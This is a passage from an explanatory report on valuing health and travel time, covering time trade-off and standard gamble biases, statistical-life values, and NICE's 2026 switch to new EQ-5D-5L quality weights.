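Standard gambles usually give higher weights than time trade-offs. The traditional explanation is that people care less about years in the distant future. Suppose someone places 60% of the value of her next ten years on the first five. If five healthy years seem as good to her as ten years in the state, the true weight is 0.6, but the time trade-off formula gives 0.5. The standard gamble avoids this error because the life in the state and the life in full health last equally long.

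If this were the whole explanation, standard gambles would give the right values and time trade-offs would give values that are too low. But several studies had found that time trade-offs reflected people's preferences better, so *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities…* (Bleichrodt, 2002) added three more influences.

The first concerns risk. People tend to treat probabilities above about 35% as smaller than they are, and those below it as larger. Answers to standard gambles are usually well above 35%. If a 70% chance of success feels like 55%, someone who is undecided between the gamble and the health state at 70% values the state at 0.55.

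Loss aversion raises the weights from both methods. People treat the state they are told to imagine as their starting point, so giving up years in the time trade-off feels like a loss, and so does risking death in the standard gamble. They demand more healthy years or better odds in return. Bleichrodt points out that loss aversion should lower the weights instead if the time trade-off is reversed and people are asked how many years in the state would match a fixed number of healthy years.

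People also focus more on whatever quantity they have to state. In a time trade-off they state a number of years, so they are reluctant to give any up.

| Influence | Weight from the time trade-off | Weight from the standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Caring less about later years | Too low | No effect |
| Misweighting probabilities | No effect | Usually too high |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
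| Attention to the quantity they must state | Too high | Could go either way |

Time trade-offs may therefore do well because their errors roughly cancel. If so, correcting them only for impatience would make them worse. The correction is small in any case, changing the weights by about 0.03 on average in Van der Pol and Roux's *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*. Both the corrected and uncorrected weights passed the paper's consistency test, so the test couldn't show which were better.

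### The same people, asked twice

*QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) tested Bleichrodt's account on 97 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined being healthy until age 50 and then living with a disease for 20 years. They valued three states by both methods. Separate questions measured how each student felt about later years, losses and probabilities, and the researchers used the answers to correct the weights.

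| State | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with mobility and usual activities | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Moderate problems with mobility, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Moderate problems with mobility and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

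The uncorrected gaps are large enough to affect decisions. Suppose a treatment costs £100,000 and restores someone with severe pain to full health for ten years. The treatment gains 6.1 QALYs under the time trade-off, at about £16,400 each, but 4.8 QALYs under the standard gamble, at about £20,700 each.

After the correction, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant, which supports Bleichrodt's explanation. But when the researchers instead made the correction using standard formulas for the students' attitudes to time and probability, differences of about 0.1 remained.

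The corrected weights are also hard to believe, and two methods can agree even when both are wrong. A weight of 0.49 means that 20 years with slight problems in walking and daily activities are worth only about ten healthy years. The Dutch value set gives the same state 0.88.

Small changes in procedure can matter as much as the choice of method. In *A comparison of individual and collective decision making…*, Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020) had 163 students value three states by both methods. Standard gambles gave weights 0.03 higher on average, and the gap was larger for the worst state. Letting students discuss their answers in pairs didn't narrow the gap. Asking the same questions again raised the weights by 0.03 on average, as much as the average difference between the methods. In British interviews about osteoarthritis, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon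 matters*, found that weights tended to be lower when people considered their whole remaining life expectancy instead of ten years.

The standard gamble can also give lower weights than the time trade-off. Guest, Sladkevicius and colleagues (2013), in *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States*, interviewed 207 British adults about an incurable cancer and asked them to imagine having two years to live. The standard gamble gave lower weights than the time trade-off for all four stages of the disease, and ratings were lower still. The state in which the cancer was growing got 0.30 by time trade-off and 0.10 on the rating scale, while the state in which treatment had removed all signs of it got 0.60 and 0.33.

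Bleichrodt's account could explain part of this reversal. People have little reason to discount the second of two years, so the main error that lowers time trade-off values would disappear. And where weights are below about 0.35, people exaggerate the chance of success, which makes standard gamble values too low. This second error would mostly affect the worst stages, though, and the reversal appeared in all of them.

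### Nobody buys a health state

All these comparisons are between hypothetical answers. A commuter can pay a toll to save ten minutes, but nobody can give up three years of life in exchange for seven years without pain. Surgery sometimes comes close to a standard gamble, since a patient may accept a small risk of dying to fix a bad knee. But surgeons can't promise full health, patients may misunderstand the odds, and many follow their doctor's advice without making the trade-off themselves.

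So nobody can measure hypothetical bias in most health-state values the way Small and colleagues measured it in the value of time. If two survey methods give values that differ by 0.1, at least one value is wrong, but we cannot tell which or by how much. The other available comparison is between the values given by people who imagine a state and those given by people who live in it.

The sarcoma study seems to show a large difference of this kind. The public gave growing cancer a weight of 0.30, whereas Guest and colleagues cite a separate study in which patients' weight was 0.56. One possible reason is adaptation, since people with a serious illness may adjust their standards and come to rate their lives more highly than outsiders would.

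The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because the patients' figure comes from the EQ-5D, on which patients only describe their health. The weights that turn those descriptions into scores normally come from the public. The higher figure may therefore mean that patients reported fewer problems than the interviewers' description of the disease suggested. The patient study also included only people who had responded well to chemotherapy.

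Among the 207 people interviewed, the 9% who had some kind of cancer gave lower weights than everyone else, whereas adaptation would lead them to give higher ones. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the difference disappeared in the time trade-offs, but people with cancer still gave weights 0.10 to 0.12 lower in the standard gambles. Only about 19 people had cancer, and there is no sign that they had this particular cancer, so neither result is much evidence about patients in general.

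*Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* made a more direct comparison in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The patients valued their own health by time trade-off and also filled in a questionnaire that researchers score with the public's weights. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. One suggested reason is that people want different things from life, whereas a public value set gives a limitation the same weight for everyone. Being unable to walk more than a block is a serious limitation for a keen walker, but it may hardly matter to someone who prefers to stay at home.

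If patients value living with an illness more highly than the public does, using their values raises the measured benefit of treatments that prolong life with the illness and lowers that of treatments that cure it. With a weight of 0.56 for growing cancer, a drug that lets someone live another year in that state gains 0.56 QALYs, compared with 0.30 using the public's weight. But a treatment that restores someone from that state to full health for a year gains 0.44 QALYs instead of 0.70.

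### What people choose and what they experience

*Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* (Dolan and Kahneman, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of utility. *Decision utility* is how much people want an outcome, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad it feels when it happens. Economists' methods for valuing health measure decision utility. Dolan and Kahneman argue that this is unlikely to reveal much about experienced utility, and that economists should measure experience instead.

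Someone who imagines needing a wheelchair may think mostly about the day they stop walking, while someone who has used one for ten years probably thinks about other things most of the time. Asking the first person more carefully, or with real money at stake, wouldn't necessarily bring their answer closer to the second person's experience.

Their criticism therefore applies to revealed preferences too. If people could buy health states, their purchases would show what they wanted beforehand, and some of those purchases would turn out to be mistakes. The Office of Health Economics (2011), a British research body, traces the emphasis on wanting partly to Irving Fisher, who described utility as "wantability" in 1918. Accounts of utility based on feelings became less influential as economists came to measure it through behaviour.

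The usual reply is that QALYs guide public spending, so the public's values should count. Devlin and colleagues explain that members of the public matter both as taxpayers and as potential patients. The public can say in advance which illnesses it most wants to avoid, much as people choose insurance before they know whether they will fall ill. Relying on patients could also have odd results. If people adapted almost completely to losing a leg, preventing amputations would gain very few QALYs, although most people would pay a great deal to keep their legs.

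This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show that the public knows what the health states are like. Taxpayers who want their money to relieve suffering have reason to want accurate information about how much people suffer. Someone can accept the public's right to set priorities and still think interviewers should tell respondents how patients live before asking for a trade-off.

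### Wages for dangerous work

Behavioural evidence is available for one outcome on the QALY scale, death. People take riskier jobs for higher pay and buy helmets and other safety equipment. From such choices, economists calculate the *value of a statistical life*, the amount that a group of people would pay in total for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for an extra $700, the value is:

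$700 ÷ 0.0001 = $7 million

Surveys ask people what they would pay for a similar reduction in risk. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) combined both kinds of evidence and estimated average values of $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer countries and about $1 million in poorer ones.

The next table compares estimates from surveys with estimates from behaviour across all countries, in millions of 2022 dollars. The simple averages are from the chapter *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, and the last row is from *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*. All figures exclude extreme estimates.

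| | Surveys | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Studies before 2009, average of all estimates | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Studies since 2009, average of all estimates | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Studies since 2009, one figure per study | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Studies since 2009, allowing for differences within and between studies | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The OECD sees the close figures in the last row as a sign that the two approaches converge. But in the newer studies, which approach gives the higher average depends on whether each estimate or each study gets equal weight. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. The OECD excluded 1.4% of the newer survey estimates as extreme, and including them would raise the survey average from $7.3 million to $60 million.

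The specific method matters more than whether it uses surveys or behaviour. Among behavioural studies, those of wages gave an average of $8.4 million and those of consumer purchases only $3.5 million. Among surveys, choice experiments gave $6.5 million and direct questions about willingness to pay gave $4.2 million. The older behavioural data came entirely from wage studies, which helps explain why the values were so high. National reviews also differ. American wage studies tend to give higher values than American surveys, while a Canadian review found that surveys gave values about twice as high as behavioural studies did.

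### Errors in both kinds of estimate

Survey respondents have to put a price on very small reductions in risk. In the newer studies, the typical reduction was 10 to 15 deaths a year per 100,000 people. If someone would pay $50 for "a bit more safety" without thinking about the numbers, the value of a statistical life comes out at $500,000 when the questionnaire offers a reduction of 1 in 10,000, and at $5 million when it offers 1 in 100,000. When researchers repeated a survey in China after 11 years, the value was 25 times as high. Rising incomes could account for this only if the value grew about three times as fast as income, which is high compared with other studies.

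Wage studies have a similar problem if workers don't know the risks they face. In the example above, workers accept $700 for an actual risk of 1 in 10,000. If they believe the risk is 2 in 10,000, they are trading money for safety at only $3.5 million per death, so the wage data overstate how much they value their lives. If they believe the job is safer than it is, the data understate that value. Studies of express lanes have the same problem when commuters misjudge the time they save.

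Researchers have imperfect information about risk too. Behavioural studies that used a detailed American census of workplace deaths produced an average estimate of $5.3 million, compared with $9.9 million for the others. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most people, or have few alternatives.

Survey and wage estimates might differ even without errors, because surveys usually measure what people would pay to become safer, while wages show what they accept for being less safe. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

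Publication bias could be a bigger problem than any of these. If researchers and journals discard low or negative estimates, the published average will be too high. The OECD cites work by Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles that corrected for this and lowered the average from wage studies by 70–80%. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2020) attributes about 90% of the published average from surveys to the bias. These corrections would cut the OECD's wage estimate from $8.4 million to about $2 million and its survey estimate from $5.1 million to about $500,000.

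The OECD made no such correction. The tests assume that the size of an estimate is unrelated to its precision. Many survey studies use statistical methods that rule out negative values, so low estimates may be missing even if no one suppressed them. But Masterman and Viscusi also suggest that researchers in other rich countries anchor on well-known American figures, including those from wages. If survey researchers prefer to report results close to the accepted figure, agreement between survey and wage estimates is weaker evidence that both are right.

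### From the value of a life to the value of a QALY

Even an accurate value of a statistical life would leave most of the QALY scale unchecked. It prices the difference between being alive and being dead, but it can't show whether moderate pain should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.8.

*The social value of a QALY* (Donaldson, Baker and colleagues, 2011) found a way to test whether the scale is consistent. The UK's transport department valued preventing a death at about £1.4 million, based on surveys. If the person saved would have lived another 40 years, that is £35,000 a year. More detailed calculations gave about £70,000 per QALY for saving people from immediate death, £35,000 for adding time at the end of life, and £10,000 for improving health without lengthening life. The last figure came from what people would pay to avoid serious injuries.

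If the quality weights matched the way people trade health against length of life, a QALY should be worth roughly the same however a person gains it. A sevenfold difference suggests that the weights are wrong, that people would pay extra to avoid sudden death, or that their answers about money don't properly reflect the size of the benefit.

Donaldson and colleagues also asked about 400 people what they would pay to avoid an illness and what risk of death they would take to be rid of it. Someone who would pay £1,000 to avoid a year of headaches, and who is undecided about a treatment with a 95% chance of success, values a QALY at:

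£1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = £20,000

Many respondents would accept only tiny risks, or none. For someone who insists on a 99.9% chance of success, the same £1,000 implies £1 million per QALY. Averaging these individual figures gave several million pounds, while using the median payment to avoid a year of illness gave £20,000 to £40,000.

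## Which value estimates held up when policy depended on them?

Transport departments and health services have to act before economists agree on what an hour of travel time is worth or how much weight to give a year lived in pain. Each adopts an official figure and applies it to hundreds of decisions. Some of these figures have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

An estimate is *policy-robust* if it passes at least one of three tests:

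- Replication: researchers using other methods, or working in other places, get about the same figure.
- Substitution: decisions stay the same when someone replaces the figure with a defensible alternative.
- Forecasting: predictions made with the figure come true after the policy changes.

An estimate can pass one test and fail another. Researchers may replicate an estimate because they all make the same mistake, and a badly wrong estimate may pass the substitution test because little depends on it.

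### Half the wage

The best-known rule of thumb in transport is that an hour of commuting is worth about half the commuter's gross hourly wage. Brownstone and Small quote Small's 1992 version, in which 50% is a reasonable average but the figure varies from perhaps 20% to 100% between industrialised cities, and by even more between groups of people. For someone who earns $30 an hour, the average is $15 and the range between cities is $6 to $30.

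Revealed values of time on the two Californian toll roads were typically 50–90% of the average wage in the sample, and the two roads' values roughly agreed once the researchers allowed for differences between the drivers. Brownstone and Small consider this consistent with the rule. Stated values on the same roads were about half as high, or roughly 25–45% of the wage, which is also within the range. The rule has replicated well enough to exclude $1 or $100 an hour for a typical commuter, but a planner can't use it to choose between a value from a survey and a value from behaviour.

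### How governments set the value of an hour

The US Department of Transportation published its first guidance in 1997, setting the value of time as a percentage of hourly income for each kind of trip. *Travel Time*, a guide for transport planners, gives the percentages as 50% for local personal trips and 70% for personal trips between cities. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) updated the income figures but left the percentages unchanged. Such an update reflects changes in American incomes but not evidence from new surveys or toll records.

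The Lyft experiments allow a rough check of the 50% rule. Median household income in 2015 was about $56,500, or $27 for each hour of a full-time working year, so the rule values an hour at about $13.60. Lyft's customers valued an hour of waiting for a car at $19.38 in 2015 dollars, about 70% of that hourly income. If waiting is no worse than riding, this suggests that the official figure is too low. But federal guidance doubles the value of waiting time, according to a comparison of state and federal values by California's transport department (Caltrans, 2026), and doubling $13.60 gives about $27, which is higher than the Lyft figure. The result of the check therefore depends on how much worse waiting is than riding.

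Official values also differ within one country. In the 2026 comparison, an hour of a public transport passenger's time is worth $16.45 in California's model and a third more, $21.80, under the federal guidance for local trips.

Britain's two most recent national studies of the value of travel time, from 2003 and 2015, used stated preference surveys of large samples of travellers (Binsuwadan, Wardman and colleagues, 2023, *The income elasticity of the value of travel time savings*). For road freight, however, the Department for Transport has valued an hour of a lorry's time at the cost of employing the driver, which is neither a stated nor a revealed preference (*Forthcoming change updates to road freight values of travel time*). The department planned to replace this method in May 2026 with guidance based on new evidence.

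British planners count the benefits of a road over 60 years, so they also need to decide how fast the value of time will grow. They assume that it rises in line with income per person. Some other countries, such as the Netherlands and France, assume a slower rise, in some cases only half as fast. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the two assumptions give:

| | Rises in line with income | Rises half as fast |
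|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour today | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| In 30 years | £15.60 | £12.50 |
| In 60 years | £24.40 | £15.70 |

By the last year, an hour is worth 56% more under the British assumption. Planners discount distant benefits, which reduces the effect on the total, but the choice still matters for long-lived projects.

The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right. Estimates of growth in the value of time tend to be lowest in surveys repeated after some years and highest in reviews that pool many studies. Binsuwadan and colleagues pooled 268 estimates from 49 studies but left out 12 estimates in which the value of time fell as income rose, which will have raised their average.

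### Would other values change which roads get built?

Time savings can make up as much as 80% of the estimated benefits of a road scheme, as Binsuwadan and colleagues point out, so halving the value of time can reduce the total by 40%. Whether this changes a decision depends on what the planner is deciding. In this invented example, each scheme costs £100 million:

| Scheme | Time savings | Other benefits | Total | Total if time is worth half as much |
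|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | £160m | £40m | £200m | £120m |
| Wider motorway | £120m | £30m | £150m | £90m |
| Safer junctions | £20m | £100m | £120m | £110m |

The bypass ranks above the motorway at any value of time, because time makes up the same share of the benefits of both. A minister with £100 million would build the bypass whether she used the official value of time or the lower one. With £200 million, she would add the motorway at the official value and the junctions at the lower one. If she built everything that was worth more than it cost, she would leave out the motorway at the lower value.

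Börjesson, Eliasson and Lundberg (2014), in *Is CBA Ranking of Transport Investments Robust?*, studied how real Swedish projects rank under cost–benefit analysis (CBA), which compares a project's benefits with its costs in money. They found that the ranking was robust when they changed the relative values of different benefits, and also when they separately changed assumptions about the future. A ranking can hold up despite a large error in the value of time if some projects are many times better value than others.

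This result is reassuring about survey-based values, which both Sweden and the UK use. If surveys understate the value of time, a government that ranks transport projects and funds the best ones from a fixed budget will still choose mostly the same projects. The error matters more when the government sets the size of the budget. To decide whether to spend another billion on roads or on hospitals, it needs the total benefit of the roads, which changes almost in proportion to the value of time.

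### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm charged drivers for entering or leaving the inner city during a trial from January to July 2006, then brought the charge back permanently in August 2007. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013) compared the outcome with the forecasts planners had used to design the scheme.

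The forecasts were accurate enough for planners to draw the right conclusions about traffic at the bottlenecks, extra passengers on public transport, driving in the centre and traffic on the roads around it. They were also considerably better than the judgement of experts who didn't use a model. But they missed the large fall in queuing times. This error came from how the model represented traffic rather than from its assumptions about what drivers want. It treated the flow on each road as steady, so it couldn't represent queues that back up and block other roads.

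The accurate forecasts are only weak evidence about the value of time. Suppose a commuter's utility from driving is 1 higher than from taking the train, which gives a 73% chance of driving. With a cost weight of −0.3 per euro, a €2 charge reduces the difference to 0.4 and the chance to 60%, so about 18% fewer commuters of this kind will drive. This calculation doesn't use the time weight, so the forecast would be the same whether an hour was worth €5 or €50 to the commuter.

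The value of time affects later steps in evaluating a congestion charge. Emptier roads attract some drivers back, and how many return depends on how much they care about speed. Planners also multiply the hours saved by the value of an hour to estimate the charge's benefit. In Stockholm, a planner who knew the exact value of time would still have underestimated that benefit, because the model predicted too few hours saved. McFadden's accurate forecast for BART is similarly limited as evidence for any single value, because the predicted share of travellers who use a new railway depends on all of the model's weights and constants together.

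### Forecasts for toll roads

The value of time matters more directly for a toll road, where drivers pay to save time. Bain (2009), in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts*, compared forecast and actual traffic for more than 100 privately financed toll roads around the world. Actual traffic averaged about 77% of the forecast.

Low stated values of time would cause the opposite error. Suppose a road saves 12 minutes for a $3 toll. The toll is worth paying for anyone who values their time at more than $15 an hour. A forecaster would expect fewer than half of drivers to pay if they used the stated median on State Route 91, about $12 an hour, but more than half if they used the revealed median, about $21. If surveys did make some of these forecasts too low, other errors more than cancelled the effect.

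One likely cause of the high forecasts is competition between bidders. A company that expects heavy traffic can offer more for the right to run a road, so the winning forecast will tend to be too high even if the average bidder's forecast is right. The economy may also grow more slowly than forecast, or the free roads may stay faster. A forecast can therefore be too high even when its value of time is correct. Suppose drivers value an hour at $20, and a forecaster who knows this expects a road with a $4 toll to save them 15 minutes. That time is worth $5 to them, so the toll is worth paying. If the road saves only 9 minutes, the time is worth $3 and the toll is not worth paying.

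To isolate an error in the value of time, researchers would have to rerun each forecast with the actual tolls, economic growth and time savings. Any remaining error would come from the choice model, but it could still be in the model's constant rather than in the value of time, since some drivers dislike toll roads however much time they save.

### The value set that NICE rejected

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Until 2026, it took its quality weights from 1993 interviews with the British public. Those interviews used an older version of the EQ-5D questionnaire, with three levels of severity instead of five. Devlin and colleagues' 2018 value set for England gave weights for the five-level version.

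NICE did not adopt Devlin and colleagues' EQ-5D-5L value set. Independent reviewers raised concerns about both the data and the statistical model. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* reports that Devlin and colleagues rejected the criticisms and published a defence. In that paper, officials asked outside experts whether anyone could fix the problems without a new study. In October 2019, NICE announced a new study with results expected by mid-2021, but the new value set came out in 2026.

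A critic at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), where several of the 2018 set's authors had worked, objected to the review. The critic argued that academics asked to find shortcomings in a study will always find some, and that there is no gold standard for a study of this kind. The weights do lack a behavioural benchmark, but reviewers can still check whether respondents understood the task and whether the model fits their answers. A study that fails these checks is a poor basis for spending decisions, even if its weights happen to be right.

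The new UK set uses answers from 1,200 people (NICE, 2025). This time, as part of the study, a separate team of experts reviewed the plan, inspected the data at several stages and checked the model for errors, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026).

### Higher weights in a narrower band

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, compared the new weights with those from 1993:

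| | 1993 weights | 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Possible health states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Weight of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average weight of all states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median weight | 0.109 | 0.336 |

The extremes are almost the same, but most states in between have moved up. One reason is that the old model subtracted an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem of any kind, which affected 211 of the 243 states.

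In Cooper's *Better data for better decisions*, a NICE adviser presents the new weights as a reflection of what people consider important today. But part of the change may come from differences between the two studies, which Biz and colleagues point out had different participants, interview methods and statistical models. Nobody can tell from the two value sets how much of the rise comes from British people minding illness less than they did in 1993.

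The rejected 2018 set offers a partial test of replication. The general shift replicated, since the 2018 set, like the 2026 set, gave higher weights than the 1993 set, over a narrower range. The weights for the most severe illness did not replicate. The worst state had a weight of −0.285 in the 2018 set, half as far below zero as in the 2026 set, so ten years in that state would count as −2.85 QALYs under the 2018 set and −5.67 under the 2026 set.

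### Rerunning 39 decisions

Biz and colleagues tested how the new weights would affect real decisions. They obtained the economic models behind 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and August 2024, replaced the old quality weights and changed nothing else. They converted the old weights into new ones using a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

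| Type of drug | Decisions | QALYs gained, average change | Cost per QALY, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other drugs that extend life | 11 | Up in 7 cases, down in 4 | Down in 7 cases, up in 4 |
| Other drugs that do not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

A simplified example shows why the new weights help one kind of drug and hurt another. Suppose full health stays at 1 and being dead at 0, but the new weights shrink every other state's distance from full health by 30%. A weight of 0.40 rises to 0.58, because its distance from full health falls from 0.60 to 0.42, and a weight of 0.70 rises to 0.79.

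A skin treatment that costs £9,000 raises a patient's weight from 0.40 to 0.70 for a year:

- Old weights: £9,000 ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = £30,000 per QALY
- New weights: £9,000 ÷ (0.79 − 0.58) = £42,900 per QALY

A cancer drug that costs £21,000 gives a patient one more year of life at a weight of 0.70:

- Old weights: £21,000 ÷ (0.70 − 0) = £30,000 per QALY
- New weights: £21,000 ÷ (0.79 − 0) = £26,600 per QALY

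The skin treatment's estimated benefit falls because it moves the patient between two health states whose values are now closer together. The cancer drug's estimated benefit rises because it keeps the patient alive in a state whose value is now further above zero, the value of being dead. Many drugs both improve health and extend life, so whether they look like better or worse value depends on which effect is larger.

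This also explains why new health weights are more disruptive than a new value of time. Road schemes tend to have similar kinds of benefit, so a higher value of time raises the estimated value of most of them together. The new health weights change how much living better counts relative to living longer, and drugs differ greatly in how much of each they offer.

### Would NICE have decided differently?

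NICE now usually looks for a cost of no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. With the average changes in the study, the cost per QALY of a drug that doesn't extend life would rise from £22,000 to about £35,500, just over the upper limit. The figure for a cancer drug would fall from £39,000 to about £34,700, just under it. Changes of this size could reverse some decisions.

Biz and colleagues don't report how many. Drug companies give the health service confidential discounts, so the published results use list prices. The researchers also ran the models with the discounted prices, which they couldn't publish, and found the same general pattern. They chose the 39 decisions to include enough drugs of each kind rather than to represent all of NICE's work, so the averages can't show the effect on the whole drugs budget.

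NICE cites the median rise of 59% for drugs that don't extend life, but warns that it comes from only 11 results, for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. It adds that most of these drugs provide few extra QALYs, so even a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. NICE also says its confidential data give it no reason to expect much harm to patients' access.

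The argument about prices holds for some drugs but not others. The extra cost of using a drug has to fall by 38% to cancel the average rise of 61.4%. If a drug costs £10,000 and replaces £9,000 of other care, the extra cost is £1,000, and a price cut of £380, or about 4%, is enough. If it replaces nothing, the company has to cut the price by 38%. Outsiders can't check which case is more common, because the real prices are secret.

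NICE's severity multiplier did pass the substitution test. For severe illnesses, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. When researchers checked 57 decisions, including the same 39, the new weights lowered the multiplier in only two.

### The decision of August 2026

NICE had decided in advance that the size of these effects would not determine whether it adopted the new weights. Its September 2025 plan called the rerun of past decisions an "educational exercise" (NICE, 2025). The rule makes sense because if officials picked weights according to which drugs they favoured, the weights would no longer represent the public's preferences.

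On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement that it would adopt the new UK value set for its medicine appraisals and guidelines. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) describes the decision for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose members sell these medicines. The association had done its own check of 71 appraisals and found the same pattern by type of treatment. It warned that patients could lose access to some medicines and asked for close monitoring.

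Under the plan NICE consulted on in April, the new weights apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE will not reopen old decisions just to use them. A psoriasis drug that NICE approved in 2024 would therefore keep its approval, but NICE could reject an equally good rival at the same price in 2027. NICE acknowledged in the consultation that people with some chronic and disabling conditions, including multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, might be worse off. It plans to brief its committees on this and remind them where its methods allow flexibility.

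### Verdicts

| Estimate | Replication | Substitution | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting time is worth half the wage | Passed, but only as a rough average | Passed for ranking Swedish projects; not for projects that barely pay | No separate test |
| Survey-based values of time | Failed against behaviour on the Californian toll roads | Same as above | No separate test |
| Stockholm's traffic model | Not tested by one city | Not tested | Passed for traffic, failed for queues |
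| Toll-road traffic forecasts | Not applicable | Not tested | Failed; the share due to the value of time is unknown |
| England value set of 2018 | Passed for the general shift, failed for the worst state | NICE rejected it before use | Makes no forecast of behaviour |
| UK value set of 2026 | Same as above | Failed for cost per QALY, mostly passed for severity multipliers | Makes no forecast of behaviour |

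## Can survey answers be corrected, or combined with behaviour?

Britain and Sweden base their official values of time on surveys, although drivers on the Californian toll roads stated values only about half as high as those their choices revealed. Some researchers have tried to deal with such gaps by changing the survey or adjusting its answers, so that the results come closer to what people would do. Others fit one model to both the unadjusted answers and the behaviour.

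### Asking people to answer as if they were paying

The most common correction is a *cheap talk* script, a short text that respondents read before the questions. It explains that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from how they act, suggests why, and asks respondents to choose as they would in real life. The name comes from game theory, where it means talk that isn't binding.

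Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that scripts lowered stated values by about 20% on average. Reviews of surveys that ask directly about payment have found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of 1.2 to about 3.1. For someone who would really pay $10, a 20% cut would lower an answer of $31 to about $25, which is still far too high, and an answer of $12 to $9.60, which is slightly too low. Penn and Hu also found that scripts work better when the bias is larger, so the cut is not uniform in practice.

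Lowering a stated value improves it only if the original was too high. Haghani and colleagues, in a companion to their review of hypothetical bias, examined 56 tests of cheap talk and other corrections. In about half, the researchers had no realistic benchmark. They compared one hypothetical survey with another and assumed they knew the direction of the bias. For travel time, where stated values are usually too low, a script that lowers them further would widen the gap. A suitable script would have to remind people how full their day is.

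It is also hard to tell which wording works. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, reviewed 172 articles and found that scripts varied widely in length, structure and effectiveness. Only a minority of the articles made the script available.

### Discounting uncertain answers

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of an answer, on the theory that people are more likely to act on answers they are sure of. They then either recode every uncertain yes as a no or drop all uncertain answers.

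Swärdh tried this with the Stockholm students who could pay to leave an experiment early. Students given the hypothetical offer also said whether they were completely certain they would do the same if it were real. Only those who were not certain significantly overstated their willingness to pay. But this evidence is weak because very few students accepted any offer.

In *Mitigating Hypothetical Bias in Value of Time Studies*, Hultkrantz and Xue (2009) asked students in Sweden and China whether they would do a 15-minute task for money. When the task was hypothetical and set for a later day, the stated value of time was too low. Among the Chinese students, recoding uncertain answers moved the estimate from too low to much too high, while dropping them reduced the error.

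For example, suppose that 50% of students would accept a real offer, but in a survey 60 out of 100 say yes and 40 say no. Of those who say yes, 35 are certain, and of those who say no, 30 are certain.

- Counting every answer gives 60% acceptance.
- Recoding uncertain yeses as noes gives 35%.
- Dropping uncertain answers gives 35 out of 65, or 54%.

Recoding can only reduce the number of yeses. This raises the estimated value of time when yes means giving up time for money, as it did here, but lowers it when yes means paying a toll to save time. Recoding would therefore have made the Californian surveys less accurate.

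Another of Hultkrantz and Xue's results casts doubt on both methods. Students with real offers reported similar certainty to students with hypothetical ones. If the certainty question measured students' doubts about what they would really do, those with real offers should have been more certain. The question may partly measure how confident people are in general.

### Giving answers consequences

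A more direct remedy is to make one of the choices binding. Researchers tell respondents that one choice will be drawn at random and carried out, as with the students in Brno who chose between going home and waiting for money. A student who needs at least 150 koruna to wait may end up with a bad deal if she accepts 120, and may miss a good one if she refuses 180. Each of the 80 answers had only a small chance of being carried out, but it was still in the student's interest to answer every one honestly. Without that incentive, students valued an hour about 30% less.

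Making a choice binding has not always changed the answers. Haghani and colleagues describe 13 such comparisons in environmental economics, with mixed results. In one, people's choices about a private good were much the same whether or not they were binding, but the bias was larger for planting trees in public places. Binding choices may have biases of their own, since people can enjoy giving to a good cause during an experiment, usually with money the researchers have just handed them. The method also works only when researchers can deliver what they offer, so it can be used for a steak but not for a railway or a different state of health.

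In a survey about a proposed railway, researchers can try to persuade respondents that officials will act on the results. A respondent who believes this, and expects to pay a share of the cost, risks paying more than the railway is worth to her if she supports it when she values it at less than her share. Vossler and colleagues concluded from theory and field experiments that people will answer truthfully about public goods if they think they have more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

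Barrage and Lee compared this approach with cheap talk and with a scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum. In that system, respondents also guess how other people will answer, and they earn points if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 40% say they would donate but the group predicted 25%, those who said they would donate earn points. Haghani and colleagues report that answers from people told the survey had consequences were statistically indistinguishable from real payments. The other two methods removed the bias for only one of the goods in the study.

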